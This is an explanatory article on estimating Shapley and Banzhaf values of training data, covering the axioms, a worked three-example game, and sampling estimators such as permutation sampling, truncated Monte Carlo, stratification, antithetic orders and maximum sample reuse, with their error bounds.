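# Shapley and Banzhaf Values for Training Data: Sampling Estimators, Their Cost, and the Sign of the Results

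## What are the Shapley and Banzhaf values of a training example?

Data valuation means assigning a number to each example in a machine-learning model's training data, according to how much that example helps the model. People use these numbers to pay data suppliers, find mislabelled examples, or decide what data to collect next. Two standard ones are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. To compute either one, you train the model on many different subsets of the data, record how much its score changes when the example joins each subset, and average those changes. The two values differ only in how much weight each subset gets in the average.

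Both values are much older than their use on training data. Lloyd Shapley introduced his in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*) and later described it as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*). The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power, where it measures how often one voter's choice decides the outcome. Lionel Penrose published it in 1946 (his figure is half of Banzhaf's), and it was reinvented several times, including by John Banzhaf in 1965 (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005, *Voting power measurement*). *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) first applied the Shapley value to training data, and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) first applied the Banzhaf value.

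### Training as a cooperative game

A player is the unit being valued, usually a single training example. Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres, treating each centre, with all its patients' records, as one player. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses whole contributors and clusters of near-identical examples as players. N denotes the set of all players and n their number. A coalition S is any subset of N, including the empty set and N itself.

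The utility U(S) is the score of a model trained only on S. The score is usually validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training. Computing U(S) once is called an evaluation. Each evaluation normally takes a complete training run, so it is natural to measure compute by the number of evaluations.

With no data, the best one can do is give the same answer every time. On a task with two equally common classes, that answer is right half the time, so the empty coalition has utility U(∅) = 0.50. Many papers set U(∅) to zero for convenience, but for accuracy it isn't zero, so it helps to write v(S) = U(S) − U(∅) for what the coalition achieves beyond having no data. Using v instead of U doesn't change the averages, because subtracting the same constant from every score leaves every change in score the same. Only statements about totals depend on which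 one is used.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). It depends heavily on S. For example, a classifier learns a lot about cats from the first photograph of a cat and almost nothing from the thousandth.

The simplest way to value an example i is to take only its marginal contribution to all the other examples, U(N) − U(N without i). This leave-one-out value requires only n + 1 evaluations for the whole dataset, but it can miss the value of an example that others can replace. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small two-dimensional dataset with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by a vote among the five closest training points. Only three training points had a nonzero leave-one-out value. After the researchers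 copied every point once, none did, because each point's copy could replace it. Most of the Shapley and Banzhaf values that had been nonzero stayed nonzero.

### The semivalue formula

A semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. For a player i, writing s for the size of S,

value(i) = Σ p(s) · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

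where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out. The weights p(0), …, p(n−1) are not negative, and over all those coalitions they add up to one. Since there are C(n−1, s) ways to choose s players from the n−1 others, the condition is Σ C(n−1, s) · p(s) = 1, with s running from 0 to n−1. The choice of p then fixes the value:

- Shapley: p(s) = 1/(n · C(n−1, s))
- Banzhaf: p(s) = 1/2^(n−1), whatever s is
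- leave-one-out: p(n−1) = 1, and zero for every smaller size

These are weights per coalition. Some papers, including *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), instead give the total weight for each coalition size s, which is C(n−1, s) times as large. Under that convention, the Shapley weight is 1/n and the Banzhaf weight is C(n−1, s)/2^(n−1). The two conventions are easy to confuse.

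A formula in *One Sample Fits All* (Li and Yu, 2024) gives probably the best intuition for how the two values differ. Suppose each of the other players joins the coalition independently with probability q, and we then add player i and record the change in utility. If q is always one half, the average change is the Banzhaf value. If we draw a new q each time, uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley value. If q is always 1, all the other players are present and the result is the leave-one-out value. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proposes a family of values that draw q from a distribution tilted towards small or large coalitions.

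### What the weights mean for coalition size

Fair coin flips over many players nearly always produce a coalition of about half of them. So the Banzhaf value, which treats all coalitions alike, is in effect an average over middle-sized ones, simply because most coalitions are middle-sized. The Shapley value treats all sizes alike, from 0 to n−1. With a thousand players the gap is enormous:

| n = 1,000 | Shapley | Banzhaf |
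|---|---|---|
| Weight on the empty coalition | 0.1% | 1/2^999 |
| Weight on sizes 0 to 99 | 10% | less than 10^−150 |
| Weight on sizes 450 to 550 | about 10% | about 99.9% |

Under the Banzhaf weights, coalition size follows a binomial distribution with mean 499.5 and standard deviation about 16, so only a little of the weight lies outside the range 450 to 550.

The Shapley value looks at coalitions of all sizes, and there are complaints about including both the smallest and the largest. Adding one example to a big dataset barely changes the score, so noise can easily hide the effect. Kwon and Zou took 200 examples, flipped the labels of a random tenth, and compared the average marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples at each size. The two groups were clearly separated at small sizes but overlapped beyond about 150 on all the datasets shown. Kwon and Zou concluded that the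 Shapley value gives weight to sizes that provide little information, and that a better value would favour small coalitions.

But the utility is least well defined for small coalitions. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of ordinary linear regression on 1,000 records with 100 input variables. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst has to make up a rule, such as adding a penalty term or treating the coalition as empty. A tenth of the Shapley weight then depends on that rule, which has little effect on the Banzhaf value. (OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, makes a similar choice by ignoring coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.) When Diehl and Wilson varied the treatment of small coalitions, Shapley rankings shifted a good deal and Banzhaf rankings very little.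 But when they transformed the score, or changed the relative weight of the two types of classification error, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings.

The same cause explains a result from Zhang and colleagues, who added points with random labels to one corner of their two-dimensional dataset. The Banzhaf values of the original points did not change, and the noise points all got zero. The total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%, because the noise points received a share. The difference probably arises because a distant point gets a vote in a five-neighbour classifier only if the coalition has fewer than five closer points, and such coalitions are tiny.

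So Kwon and Zou's proposed remedy adds weight just where Diehl and Wilson find the utility most arbitrary. Neither side has a conclusive argument, and Li and Yu report that the weights that work best in practice vary from task to task.

### A game with three examples

A case small enough to work by hand shows what the weights do. Take three training examples a, b and c, and suppose that training on each of the eight coalitions gives these accuracies:

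| Coalition | ∅ | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Example a adds 0.20 to the empty coalition, 0.10 to b, 0.02 to c, and 0.20 to b and c together. The averages by coalition size are 0.20 at size 0, 0.06 at size 1, and 0.20 at size 2. The Shapley value weights the three sizes equally, so a gets (0.20 + 0.06 + 0.20)/3 = 0.1533. The Banzhaf value weights the four coalitions equally, so a gets (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.20)/4 = 0.13. Example b is interchangeable with a, so it gets the same values.

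Adding example c raises accuracy by 0.10 for the empty coalition, lowers it by 0.08 for a alone and for b alone, and raises it by 0.02 for a and b together. Its Shapley value is (0.10 − 0.08 + 0.02)/3 = 0.0133, and its Banzhaf value is (0.10 − 0.08 − 0.08 + 0.02)/4 = −0.01, so c lowers accuracy on average when the four coalitions are weighted equally.

| Player | Average change at size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
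|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.20 | 0.1533 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| b | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.20 | 0.1533 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| c | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0.0133 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | | | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Together, the three examples raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.82, so v(N) = 0.32. The Shapley values sum to exactly 0.32, but the other values don't.

### The axioms, and whether efficiency matters

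The Shapley values always sum to v(N), which follows from an equivalent definition that Jia and colleagues also give. If the players are added one at a time in a random order, a player's Shapley value is the average change in utility when it joins, taken over all possible orders. In any single order, the changes sum to U(N) − U(∅), which is v(N), so their averages also sum to v(N).

Game theorists call this property efficiency. It is one of four conditions, or axioms, that together single out the Shapley value:

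- Dummy player: a player that adds the same amount to every coalition has that amount as its value. In particular, a player that never changes anything gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, so are the values. Accuracy on a test set, for example, is an average over test examples, and one can value the training data for each test example separately and then average.
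- Efficiency: the values of all players sum to v(N).

The raw Banzhaf value, like every semivalue other than Shapley's, satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency. Dubey, Neyman and Weber characterised the semivalues in 1981. As Tian and colleagues state the result, the semivalues are exactly the rules that satisfy the first three axioms and monotonicity, which requires that no player have a negative value in a game where adding a player never lowers the utility. Kwon and Zou add that two semivalues are the same if their totals agree for every utility.

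Without efficiency, the other axioms don't determine the Shapley value, even up to a constant factor. In one of the two 2019 papers that brought the Shapley value to training data, Ghorbani and Zou listed three conditions, essentially the axioms without efficiency, and incorrectly stated that these fix the value up to a constant factor. The raw Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both meet all three conditions, but neither is a multiple of the Shapley value. In the game above, the ratio of Banzhaf to Shapley is 0.85 for a and −0.75 for c.

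Researchers disagree about whether data values need to add up to the total, a property called efficiency. Jia and colleagues thought they did. They were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients contribute medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the payment goes back to the patients. If a value is a share of revenue, contributors will expect the shares to add up to the revenue. Kwon and Zou argue that most uses of data values need only a ranking, which stays the same if every Shapley value is multiplied by ten, even though efficiency then fails. Wang and Jia add that accuracy is usually not money, so there is no revenue to divide. A similar dispute arose in the study of voting power, where Felsenthal and Machover argue that researchers confused a voter's influence with a share of a fixed payoff and wrongly treated influence as something players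 could transfer to one another.

The critics of efficiency seem clearly right about cleaning or ranking data. The matter is less settled for payments, but even there, efficient values in units of accuracy still have to be converted into dollars, usually by splitting the budget in proportion to the values. Banzhaf values can be used in the same way. The normalised Banzhaf value is the raw value multiplied by a common factor, v(N) divided by the sum of the raw values, so that the normalised values sum to v(N). In the game above the factor is 0.32/0.25 = 1.28. Zhang and colleagues describe this normalisation as a common step in practice.

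Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so the normalised Banzhaf value must break an axiom other than efficiency. It breaks linearity, because the normalising factor depends on the utility. It also breaks the dummy axiom, because a player that adds exactly 0.05 to every coalition receives 0.05 times the factor rather than 0.05. Raw and normalised values also behave differently enough under manipulation that Burnat and Davidson insist on labelling them separately.

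### Why exact values are out of reach

The formula for player i covers all 2^(n−1) coalitions without i, and U must be evaluated on each one with and without i added, so the formula uses all 2^n subsets of the players. The same evaluations serve every player, so computing the values for all players also takes 2^n evaluations. Without some knowledge of how U behaves, no coalition can be skipped, because each U(S) has a nonzero weight in every player's Shapley and Banzhaf values. A change in any single score therefore changes all the values, if only slightly.

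Computing the values exactly takes one training run for each subset of the data, so three examples need eight runs and twenty need about a million. At one second per run, twenty examples take twelve days and thirty take 34 years. For a thousand examples, the number of runs has 302 digits. Jia and colleagues note that computing the Shapley value can be #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Nobody expects a fast exact method for those, so better bookkeeping won't solve the general case.

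Some models have enough structure to avoid this. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, only the k closest members of a coalition affect a prediction, so one can count coalitions instead of training on them. Tian and colleagues describe an exact Shapley algorithm for the case where a coalition's score is the share of those k neighbours with the right label. It sorts the training points by distance from a test point, starts with the farthest, and computes each remaining point's value from that of the point just beyond it.

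For the Banzhaf value, Zhang and colleagues score a coalition by whether its neighbours' vote gives the right class. When all votes count equally, their method takes time proportional to n·k² for each test point, which is practically linear in the dataset size n. When votes have different weights, they prove that the problem is #P-hard, but for whole-number weights they give an exact method that takes time proportional to W·k·n², where W is the largest total weight that k neighbours can have. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) covers models that predict a number instead of a class. Its algorithms can compute any semivalue from the same tables by replacing two sets of coefficients. For models without this structure, such as neural networks, one can estimate both values by training on a sample of the coalitions.

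## How does permutation sampling estimate Shapley values, and what does it cost?

A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all n! orders in which the players could join. Permutation sampling, the standard way to estimate Shapley values, averages over a random sample of those orders instead. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Mann and Shapley, who used it in 1960 to study voting in the American electoral college.

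### The algorithm

For n players and R random orders, the procedure is:

1. Compute U(∅).
2. Draw a random order of the players, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Add the players one at a time in that order. After each addition, train a model on everyone who has joined so far and record its utility.
4. Credit each player with the change in utility when it joined.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for R orders, then average each player's R credits.

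If the first order in the three-example game from the previous section is c, a, b, the utilities along the pass are 0.50, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.82, so c gets 0.10, a gets 0.02 and b gets 0.20. If the second order is a, b, c, then a gets 0.20, b gets 0.10 and c gets 0.02. Averaging the two passes gives estimates of 0.11 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.06 for c. The exact values are 0.1533, 0.1533 and 0.0133.

The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, for any R. Let S be any coalition of s players that excludes player i. Player i is credited with its marginal contribution to S exactly when the members of S arrive first, then i, then everyone else. This happens in s!·(n−1−s)! of the n! orders, a fraction 1/(n·C(n−1, s)). That fraction is the Shapley weight of S, so the expected credit is the Shapley value.

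The credits in each pass sum to v(N), so the estimates also sum to v(N) after any number of passes, even when individual estimates are inaccurate. In the example, the estimates sum to v(N) = 0.32, although the estimate for c is more than four times too high.

### Cost and variance

A pass uses each model twice, as the "after" for the player that has just joined and as the "before" for the next one. It therefore takes about n evaluations to compute one marginal contribution for every player. Sampling the same contributions separately would take 2n, two for each player.

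The orders are independent, so the variance of player i's estimate is σ²/R, where σ² is the variance of i's marginal contribution over random orders. Halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. One can estimate σ from the credits and use it to put an error bar on every value.

Players with small values are the hardest to estimate. In the three-example game, c's credit is 0.10, 0.02 or −0.08, each in a third of the orders. The standard deviation σ of that credit is 0.074, more than five times c's Shapley value. After 30 passes, the standard error would still be as large as the value, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in six.

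Estimates also vary between runs on real data. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, valued images of clothing with a naive Bayes classifier, using 1,000 orders, and repeated the calculation 50 times. The spread between repeats was still large compared with the values. The researchers worry that two runs could put different prices on the same data in a data market.

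### How many orders guarantee a given error?

Jia and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean. Let r be the range of the utility, which is 1 for accuracy. A marginal contribution then lies between −r and r, and for R orders the inequality gives

P(|estimate − value| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−R·t²/(2r²)).

The goal is an overall error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the overall error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all players (the ℓ2 norm). It is enough for every player's error to stay below ε/√n, and for each player to miss that target with probability at most δ/n. Putting t = ε/√n and setting the right-hand side equal to δ/n gives

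R = (2r²n/ε²)·log(2n/δ).

At n evaluations per pass, the total grows like n² log n.

With 1,000 examples, accuracy as the utility, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.1 million passes. That is 2.1 billion training runs, or 67 years at one second each. Even then, the error allowed for each example's value is about 0.003, while the average value is only 0.0004 if the 1,000 examples together raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90.

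The bound is very pessimistic because it allows for credits as extreme as −1 and 1 in every pass. If σ were 0.02, a player's standard error would fall to 0.0004 after 2,500 passes, which would still require 2.5 million training runs.

The problem gets worse as datasets grow, because the values shrink. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies data owners who pool their datasets, with a utility that depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. Adding one owner to k others shifts that average by roughly 1/k, and averaging 1/k over all coalition sizes gives a value that shrinks like (log n)/n. An estimator's error must be smaller than this to be useful. The paper proves that the relative error of permutation sampling tends to zero if the number of orders grows faster than n²/(log n)². For n = 1,000, that expression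 is about 21,000.

This requirement also looks too strict, because it rests on a worst-case variance. In simulations with up to 3,500 owners, the error of permutation sampling fell faster than the theory predicted. Tamine and colleagues explain that most of the coalitions in a random order are large, so the credits get smaller as n grows. Under their assumptions, a credit is at most a constant divided by k, so σ² is at most proportional to 1/n. By that calculation, any number of orders that grows faster than n/(log n)² would be enough, which is a factor of n fewer than the requirement. But they computed the simulated utility from a formula, without training a model, and they say their assumptions don't cover utilities from complex training procedures.

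### Stopping a pass early

The end of a pass takes the most compute and is usually the least informative, because the model is training on nearly all the data and one more example changes little. Ghorbani and Zou therefore use truncated Monte Carlo, which stops a pass as soon as the utility comes within a set tolerance of U(N) and gives every remaining player zero credit for that pass. To choose the tolerance, they resample the test set and measure how much the score varies, since they see no point in estimating values more precisely than the score can be measured.

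In an experiment on synthetic datasets, evaluating only the first 25% of each permutation produced values with a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, this takes about a sixteenth of the compute of a full pass, so truncation is worthwhile for anyone who needs only a rough ranking.

The tolerance is hard to choose. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which values the Amazon reviews used in a language model's summary, compares eight tolerances. The small ones saved little over ordinary permutation sampling, and the large ones made the estimates worse. The savings also depend on how the utility is computed. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) compares two methods that replace training with calculations on a matrix of similarities between examples, one using the full matrix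 and the other a compressed version. With the same number of orders and the same stopping rule, the two methods can stop at different points. The number of orders therefore doesn't determine the cost of a truncated run, and the paper also reports the percentage of coalitions evaluated before stopping.

Truncation adds a bias that more passes don't remove. With a tolerance of 0.03 in the three-example game, a pass that starts with a and b stops at 0.80 and gives c zero instead of 0.02. Over all six orders, this halves the average for c, the weakest player, from 0.0133 to 0.0067 and leaves a and b unchanged, even though the tolerance is small compared with the total of 0.32.

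Tian and colleagues say that the threshold bounds the bias. Under Ghorbani and Zou's rule, it bounds the total bias, because the credits skipped in a pass add up to the gap between U(N) and the utility at the stopping point. It also bounds each player's bias if the utility is monotone, meaning that adding a player never lowers it. Otherwise, a large gain and a large loss can cancel in the skipped part, and truncation sets both to zero.

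### Updating one model along the pass

Consecutive coalitions in a pass differ by one player. Jia and colleagues point out that if a model can be updated with new data, it does not have to be retrained from scratch for each coalition, and one run through the training set gives every marginal contribution in the pass. This reduces the number of full training runs needed for the same guarantee from the order of n² log n to n log n. The model still has to be scored on the test set after every addition.

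Neural networks don't allow exact updates of this kind. Ghorbani and Zou's Gradient Shapley takes a single gradient step on each player's data as the player joins and scores the model after each step. The agreement with truncated Monte Carlo varied a lot:

| Task | Correlation with truncated Monte Carlo |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 1,000 synthetic examples | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Neural network, 1,000 synthetic examples | 0.80 to 0.88 |
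| Breast cancer prediction | 0.86 |
| Skin cancer prediction | 0.77 |
| Clothing images, some mislabelled | 0.62 |
| Flower images, some mislabelled | 0.57 |

A model that has taken one gradient step per example differs from one trained properly on the same examples, and its score also depends on their order. Gradient Shapley therefore estimates the values of a somewhat different game, and extra passes don't remove this difference. It may still be good enough in practice, since it found mislabelled examples about as well as truncated Monte Carlo and better than leave-one-out.

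### Fixing the number of samples at each coalition size

In a random order, a player is equally likely to land in any position. Over 150 passes with 100 players, a player lands first 1.5 times on average, but it might land first four times or never. Credits for early positions tend to be much larger than the rest, so this chance variation greatly affects the player's estimated value.

Wu and colleagues use stratified sampling. For each player and each coalition size, they draw a fixed number of random coalitions and average the player's marginal contributions, then average the results over the sizes. They prove that if the number of samples for each size is proportional to the standard deviation of the contributions at that size, the variance is never higher than that of permutation sampling with the same total number of samples. Because these standard deviations aren't known in advance,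 they instead make the number of samples for size k proportional to (k+1)^a. Setting a = 0 gives every size the same number of samples, and a negative a gives more to small coalitions, where contributions vary more.

They tested this on 100 examples from each of nine datasets, with logistic regression, 150 samples and 30 repeats:

| Method | Variance of the estimates (× 10⁻⁶), range over the nine datasets |
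|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 55 to 79 |
| Stratified, a = 0 | 2.3 to 4.9 |
| Stratified, a = −1/2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Stratified, a = −1 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Stratified, a = −2 | 2.3 to 3.2 |

With a = −1, the variance of the stratified estimates is 22 to 43 times lower than that of permutation sampling for the same number of samples. But each stratified sample requires twice as many training runs, because it needs one model trained with the player and one without. The stratified estimates therefore took about 30,000 training runs, and permutation sampling took about 15,000. With equal training runs, the variance would still be roughly 11 to 22 times lower.

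Most of the gain already appears at a = 0, which suggests that random variation in position caused most of the variance. Some of the variance may come from defining U(∅) as zero, as Wu and colleagues do. If their experiments used that definition, the first player in each order was credited with the full accuracy of a model trained on one example. A credit of 0.5 for the first player would add about 17 × 10⁻⁶ to the variance of permutation sampling, roughly a quarter of what they measured. Setting U(∅) to the accuracy of random guessing would remove most of that addition without extra computation.

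Even with one sample per coalition size for each player, stratification takes 2n² evaluations, or two million for 1,000 examples. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues, who used Shapley values to score a model's input features, had to leave it out on their two largest problems, which had 90 and 107 features. The estimates also no longer sum exactly to v(N), because each player gets its own sample of coalitions.

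### Pairing each order with its reverse

Antithetic sampling pairs each random order with its reverse. A player that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so a large credit tends to be paired with a small one, and their average varies less. If ρ is the correlation between a player's credits in an order and in its reverse, the variance of the estimate over R orders, counting the reversed ones, is σ²(1 + ρ)/R. Pairing doesn't change the number of evaluations, so it helps whenever ρ is negative.

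Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing samplers on six tabular datasets, using decision-tree models for which exact Shapley values are available. Reversed pairs had the lowest error of the five in every experiment. The team then built larger sets of orders that are all far apart from one another, and with enough samples these had lower error than reversed pairs on all six datasets.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that sampling each order together with its reverse gives unbiased estimates, with an error that is approximately normal for large samples. They also prove that if no interaction involves more than two players, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. When two players interact, the one that arrives later gets the credit for the interaction. Reversing the order gives that credit to the other player, so averaging the two orders gives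 each player half, which is the Shapley share.

This no longer holds when three or more players interact. The three-example game has a strong three-way interaction, and pairing there raises the variance of a's estimate to 1.8 times that of independent orders for the same number of evaluations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) helps to explain when this happens. Any utility splits into an odd part, ½[U(S) − U(N∖S)], and an even part, ½[U(S) + U(N∖S)], and only the odd part affects Shapley values. The even parts cancel in a reversed pair, which removes noise, but the pair gives only one independent draw of the odd part, while two separate orders give two. Pairing therefore reduces variance only if a player's credits vary more through the even part than through the odd part.

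It's unclear how much sampling orders in pairs helps with training data. Mitchell and colleagues valued input features in their experiments, and Mayer and Wüthrich used small artificial games. Learning curves often rise steeply and then flatten, a shape that makes pairing less effective. In the extreme case where only the first player to arrive gets any credit, pairs and independent orders have almost the same variance.

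### Two credits per model

Whatever order the players join in, each model trained in a pass contributes to the credits of only two players, the one that just joined and the one that joins next. Several methods make more use of each model. *Local Shapley* (2026) deals with models in which only some of the training examples affect a given prediction. It uses each sampled coalition to update the credits of all those examples at once, and avoids retraining when the same coalition comes up for several test points.

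Mayer and Wüthrich compare paired orders with KernelSHAP, which fits Shapley values by regression to the utilities of random coalitions and so uses every coalition to estimate every player's value. In a game with ten players, paired orders had clearly lower variance per sample. But a pair of orders takes 20 evaluations and a pair of coalitions takes two, and KernelSHAP had lower variance once they corrected for that. For general utilities, Jia and colleagues estimate the differences between all pairs of players' values from one shared set of random coalitions. This reduces the n² log n evaluations of permutation sampling to the order of n(log n)² for the same guarantee.

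## How does random-subset sampling estimate Banzhaf values, and what does it cost?

A player's Banzhaf value is its average marginal contribution when every other player joins the coalition independently with probability 1/2, so it can be estimated by training models on coalitions sampled this way. Paired subset sampling uses each trained model to estimate one player's value, while maximum sample reuse (MSR) uses each model to estimate every player's value.

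### Paired subset sampling

To estimate player i's value from R samples:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the other players, and let S be the coalition of those that come up heads.
2. Train one model on S and another on S ∪ {i}, and record the difference in utility.
3. Repeat R times and average the differences.

Then start again with fresh coalitions for the next player. The coin tosses give every coalition its Banzhaf weight, so the estimates are unbiased.

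All n players together take 2nR evaluations, twice as many as R permutation passes, because each model in a pass serves two neighbouring players and each model here serves only one. Most of the extra evaluations could be avoided by drawing one coalition from all n players and then switching each player in turn, removing it if it is in and adding it if it is out. This gives one marginal contribution per player for n + 1 evaluations. But Wang and Jia analyse the plain version, which they call simple Monte Carlo, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses it as a baseline.

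In the three-example game, c's marginal contribution is 0.10, −0.08, −0.08 or 0.02 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.075. After 50 samples the standard error is 0.011, slightly larger than the magnitude of c's Banzhaf value, −0.01. The 50 samples take 100 evaluations, whereas evaluating all eight coalitions would give the exact values of all three players. Sampling is useful only when there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all.

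The guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for permutation sampling. If the utility is accuracy, R = (2/ε²)·log(2n/δ) samples per player are enough to keep every player's error within ε (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the errors) with probability at least 1 − δ. This takes (4n/ε²)·log(2n/δ) evaluations in all. Keeping the ℓ2 norm below ε means replacing ε with ε/√n, which adds another factor of n. Wang and Jia's proof treats marginal contributions as having a range of 1, but they can run from −1 to 1. This makes their constant four times too small but doesn't affect how the number of evaluations grows.

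### Maximum sample reuse

Because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, the Banzhaf value of player i equals the mean utility of all coalitions that contain i minus the mean utility of all coalitions that don't. Estimating it therefore doesn't require evaluating the same coalition both with and without i.

MSR draws m coalitions once, tossing a coin for each of the n players, and trains one model on each. For every player i it then computes

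estimate(i) = mean utility of the sampled coalitions with i − mean utility of the sampled coalitions without i.

Random-subset sampling takes m evaluations, regardless of the number of players. It resembles a randomised trial that tests n treatments at once. Because the coin flip for player i is independent of the others, coalitions with and without i have the same mix of other players on average.

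Suppose that six draws in the three-example game give the coalitions ab, c, bc, abc, b and ∅, with utilities 0.80, 0.60, 0.62, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.50. Each player splits these six scores differently:

| Player | Coalitions with it | Mean | Coalitions without it | Mean | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ab, abc | 0.810 | c, bc, b, ∅ | 0.605 | 0.205 | 0.13 |
| b | ab, bc, abc, b | 0.735 | c, ∅ | 0.550 | 0.185 | 0.13 |
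| c | c, bc, abc | 0.680 | ab, b, ∅ | 0.667 | 0.013 | −0.01 |

The estimates are poor, and the one for c has the wrong sign, but each of the three uses all six scores. With six evaluations, paired sampling would have produced only one marginal contribution per player.

### The random group sizes

Only two of the six coalitions happened to contain a, and four contained b. The two group sizes are random, and this complicates the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality needs an average over a fixed number of terms. Wang and Jia deal with this as follows:

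1. They replace both group sizes with their expected size, m/2. The result is a plain average of m independent terms, each equal to 2U(S) or −2U(S), so Hoeffding's inequality applies.
2. They bound the gap between this substitute and the real estimate. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 4/m times the distance between m/2 and the number of coalitions that contain i.
3. That number follows a binomial distribution, and a second use of Hoeffding's inequality shows that it is rarely far from m/2.

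Allowing half of ε for each source of error gives

P(|estimate − value| ≥ ε) ≤ 5·exp(−mε²/32).

The substitute is useful only for the proof. In the example it would estimate the value of a as −0.27, because it adds two scores and subtracts four. It also depends on the zero point of the utility, so subtracting 0.50 from every score would change the estimate to 0.07. The real estimator divides by the actual group sizes, so a constant added to every score cancels out.

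If either group is empty, MSR sets the estimate to zero. With m sampled coalitions, this happens to each player with probability 2/2^m, which is 1 in 32 for m = 6 and negligible for m = 100.

### The bounds

These are the numbers of evaluations that guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, leaving out constant factors:

| | Largest error of any player (ℓ∞) | Overall error (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
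| Paired sampling | (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) | (n²/ε²)·log(n/δ) |
| MSR | (1/ε²)·log(n/δ) | (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) |

MSR reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of n in both columns because it does not draw new samples for each player. For 1,000 players, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the ℓ∞ guarantee takes 4.2 million evaluations with paired sampling and 37,000 with MSR. The reduction is 115-fold rather than 1,000-fold because of the constants in the bounds.

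For a fixed error ε, the ℓ∞ bound for MSR grows only with the logarithm of n. This is of limited use because the values shrink as the dataset grows, so telling one example from another takes a smaller ε, and the number of sampled subsets needed grows with 1/ε².

Wang and Jia also prove that any method needs at least (1 − 2δ)/(2ε) evaluations to keep every player's error below ε. They consider one player, x, in two kinds of game. In the first, x never changes the utility, so its value is zero. In the second, x raises the utility from 0 to 1 only for a randomly chosen share 2ε of the coalitions, so its value is 2ε. A method that is accurate to within ε must distinguish the two kinds, which requires finding at least one coalition where x changes the utility. Each evaluation finds one with probability at most 2ε, so the method needs on the order of 1/ε evaluations.

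With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is five evaluations, while MSR's guarantee requires 37,000. Wang and Jia call MSR close to optimal, with an extra factor of 1/ε. This understates the gap, but MSR is probably closer to optimal than their lower bound shows. Suppose each coalition's utility is 0 or 1 by an independent coin toss, and the coins for coalitions containing x may be slightly biased, by an amount of order ε. Detecting such a bias takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, whichever coalitions one picks. So for arbitrary utilities, no method can do much better than MSR's 1/ε².

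### Small tests with known answers

Wang and Jia tested both estimators on ten synthetic data points with two features each. The label was the sign of the sum of the features, and the utility was the test accuracy of a logistic regression, which reached about 80% with all ten points. Training involved no randomness, and with only 1,024 coalitions they could compute the exact values. As the number of samples grew, MSR's error fell much faster than paired sampling's. MSR's results also varied much less between runs.

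This is weak evidence on its own, because the comparison shows the estimates for only one of the ten points over five runs, and in such a small game most coalitions are tiny and easy to cover.

A second test gave a similar result. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), Li and Yu estimated a close relative of the Banzhaf value for 16 training examples, for which exact values take 65,536 evaluations. They compared an MSR estimator with two estimators based on marginal contributions, using the same average number of evaluations per example and ten random seeds. The MSR estimator was clearly the most accurate.

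MSR has a weakness that doesn't appear in these tests. The coalitions in the two groups also differ in their other members, which adds noise that pairing would remove. Whether reusing samples makes up for this noise depends on the game and the budget.

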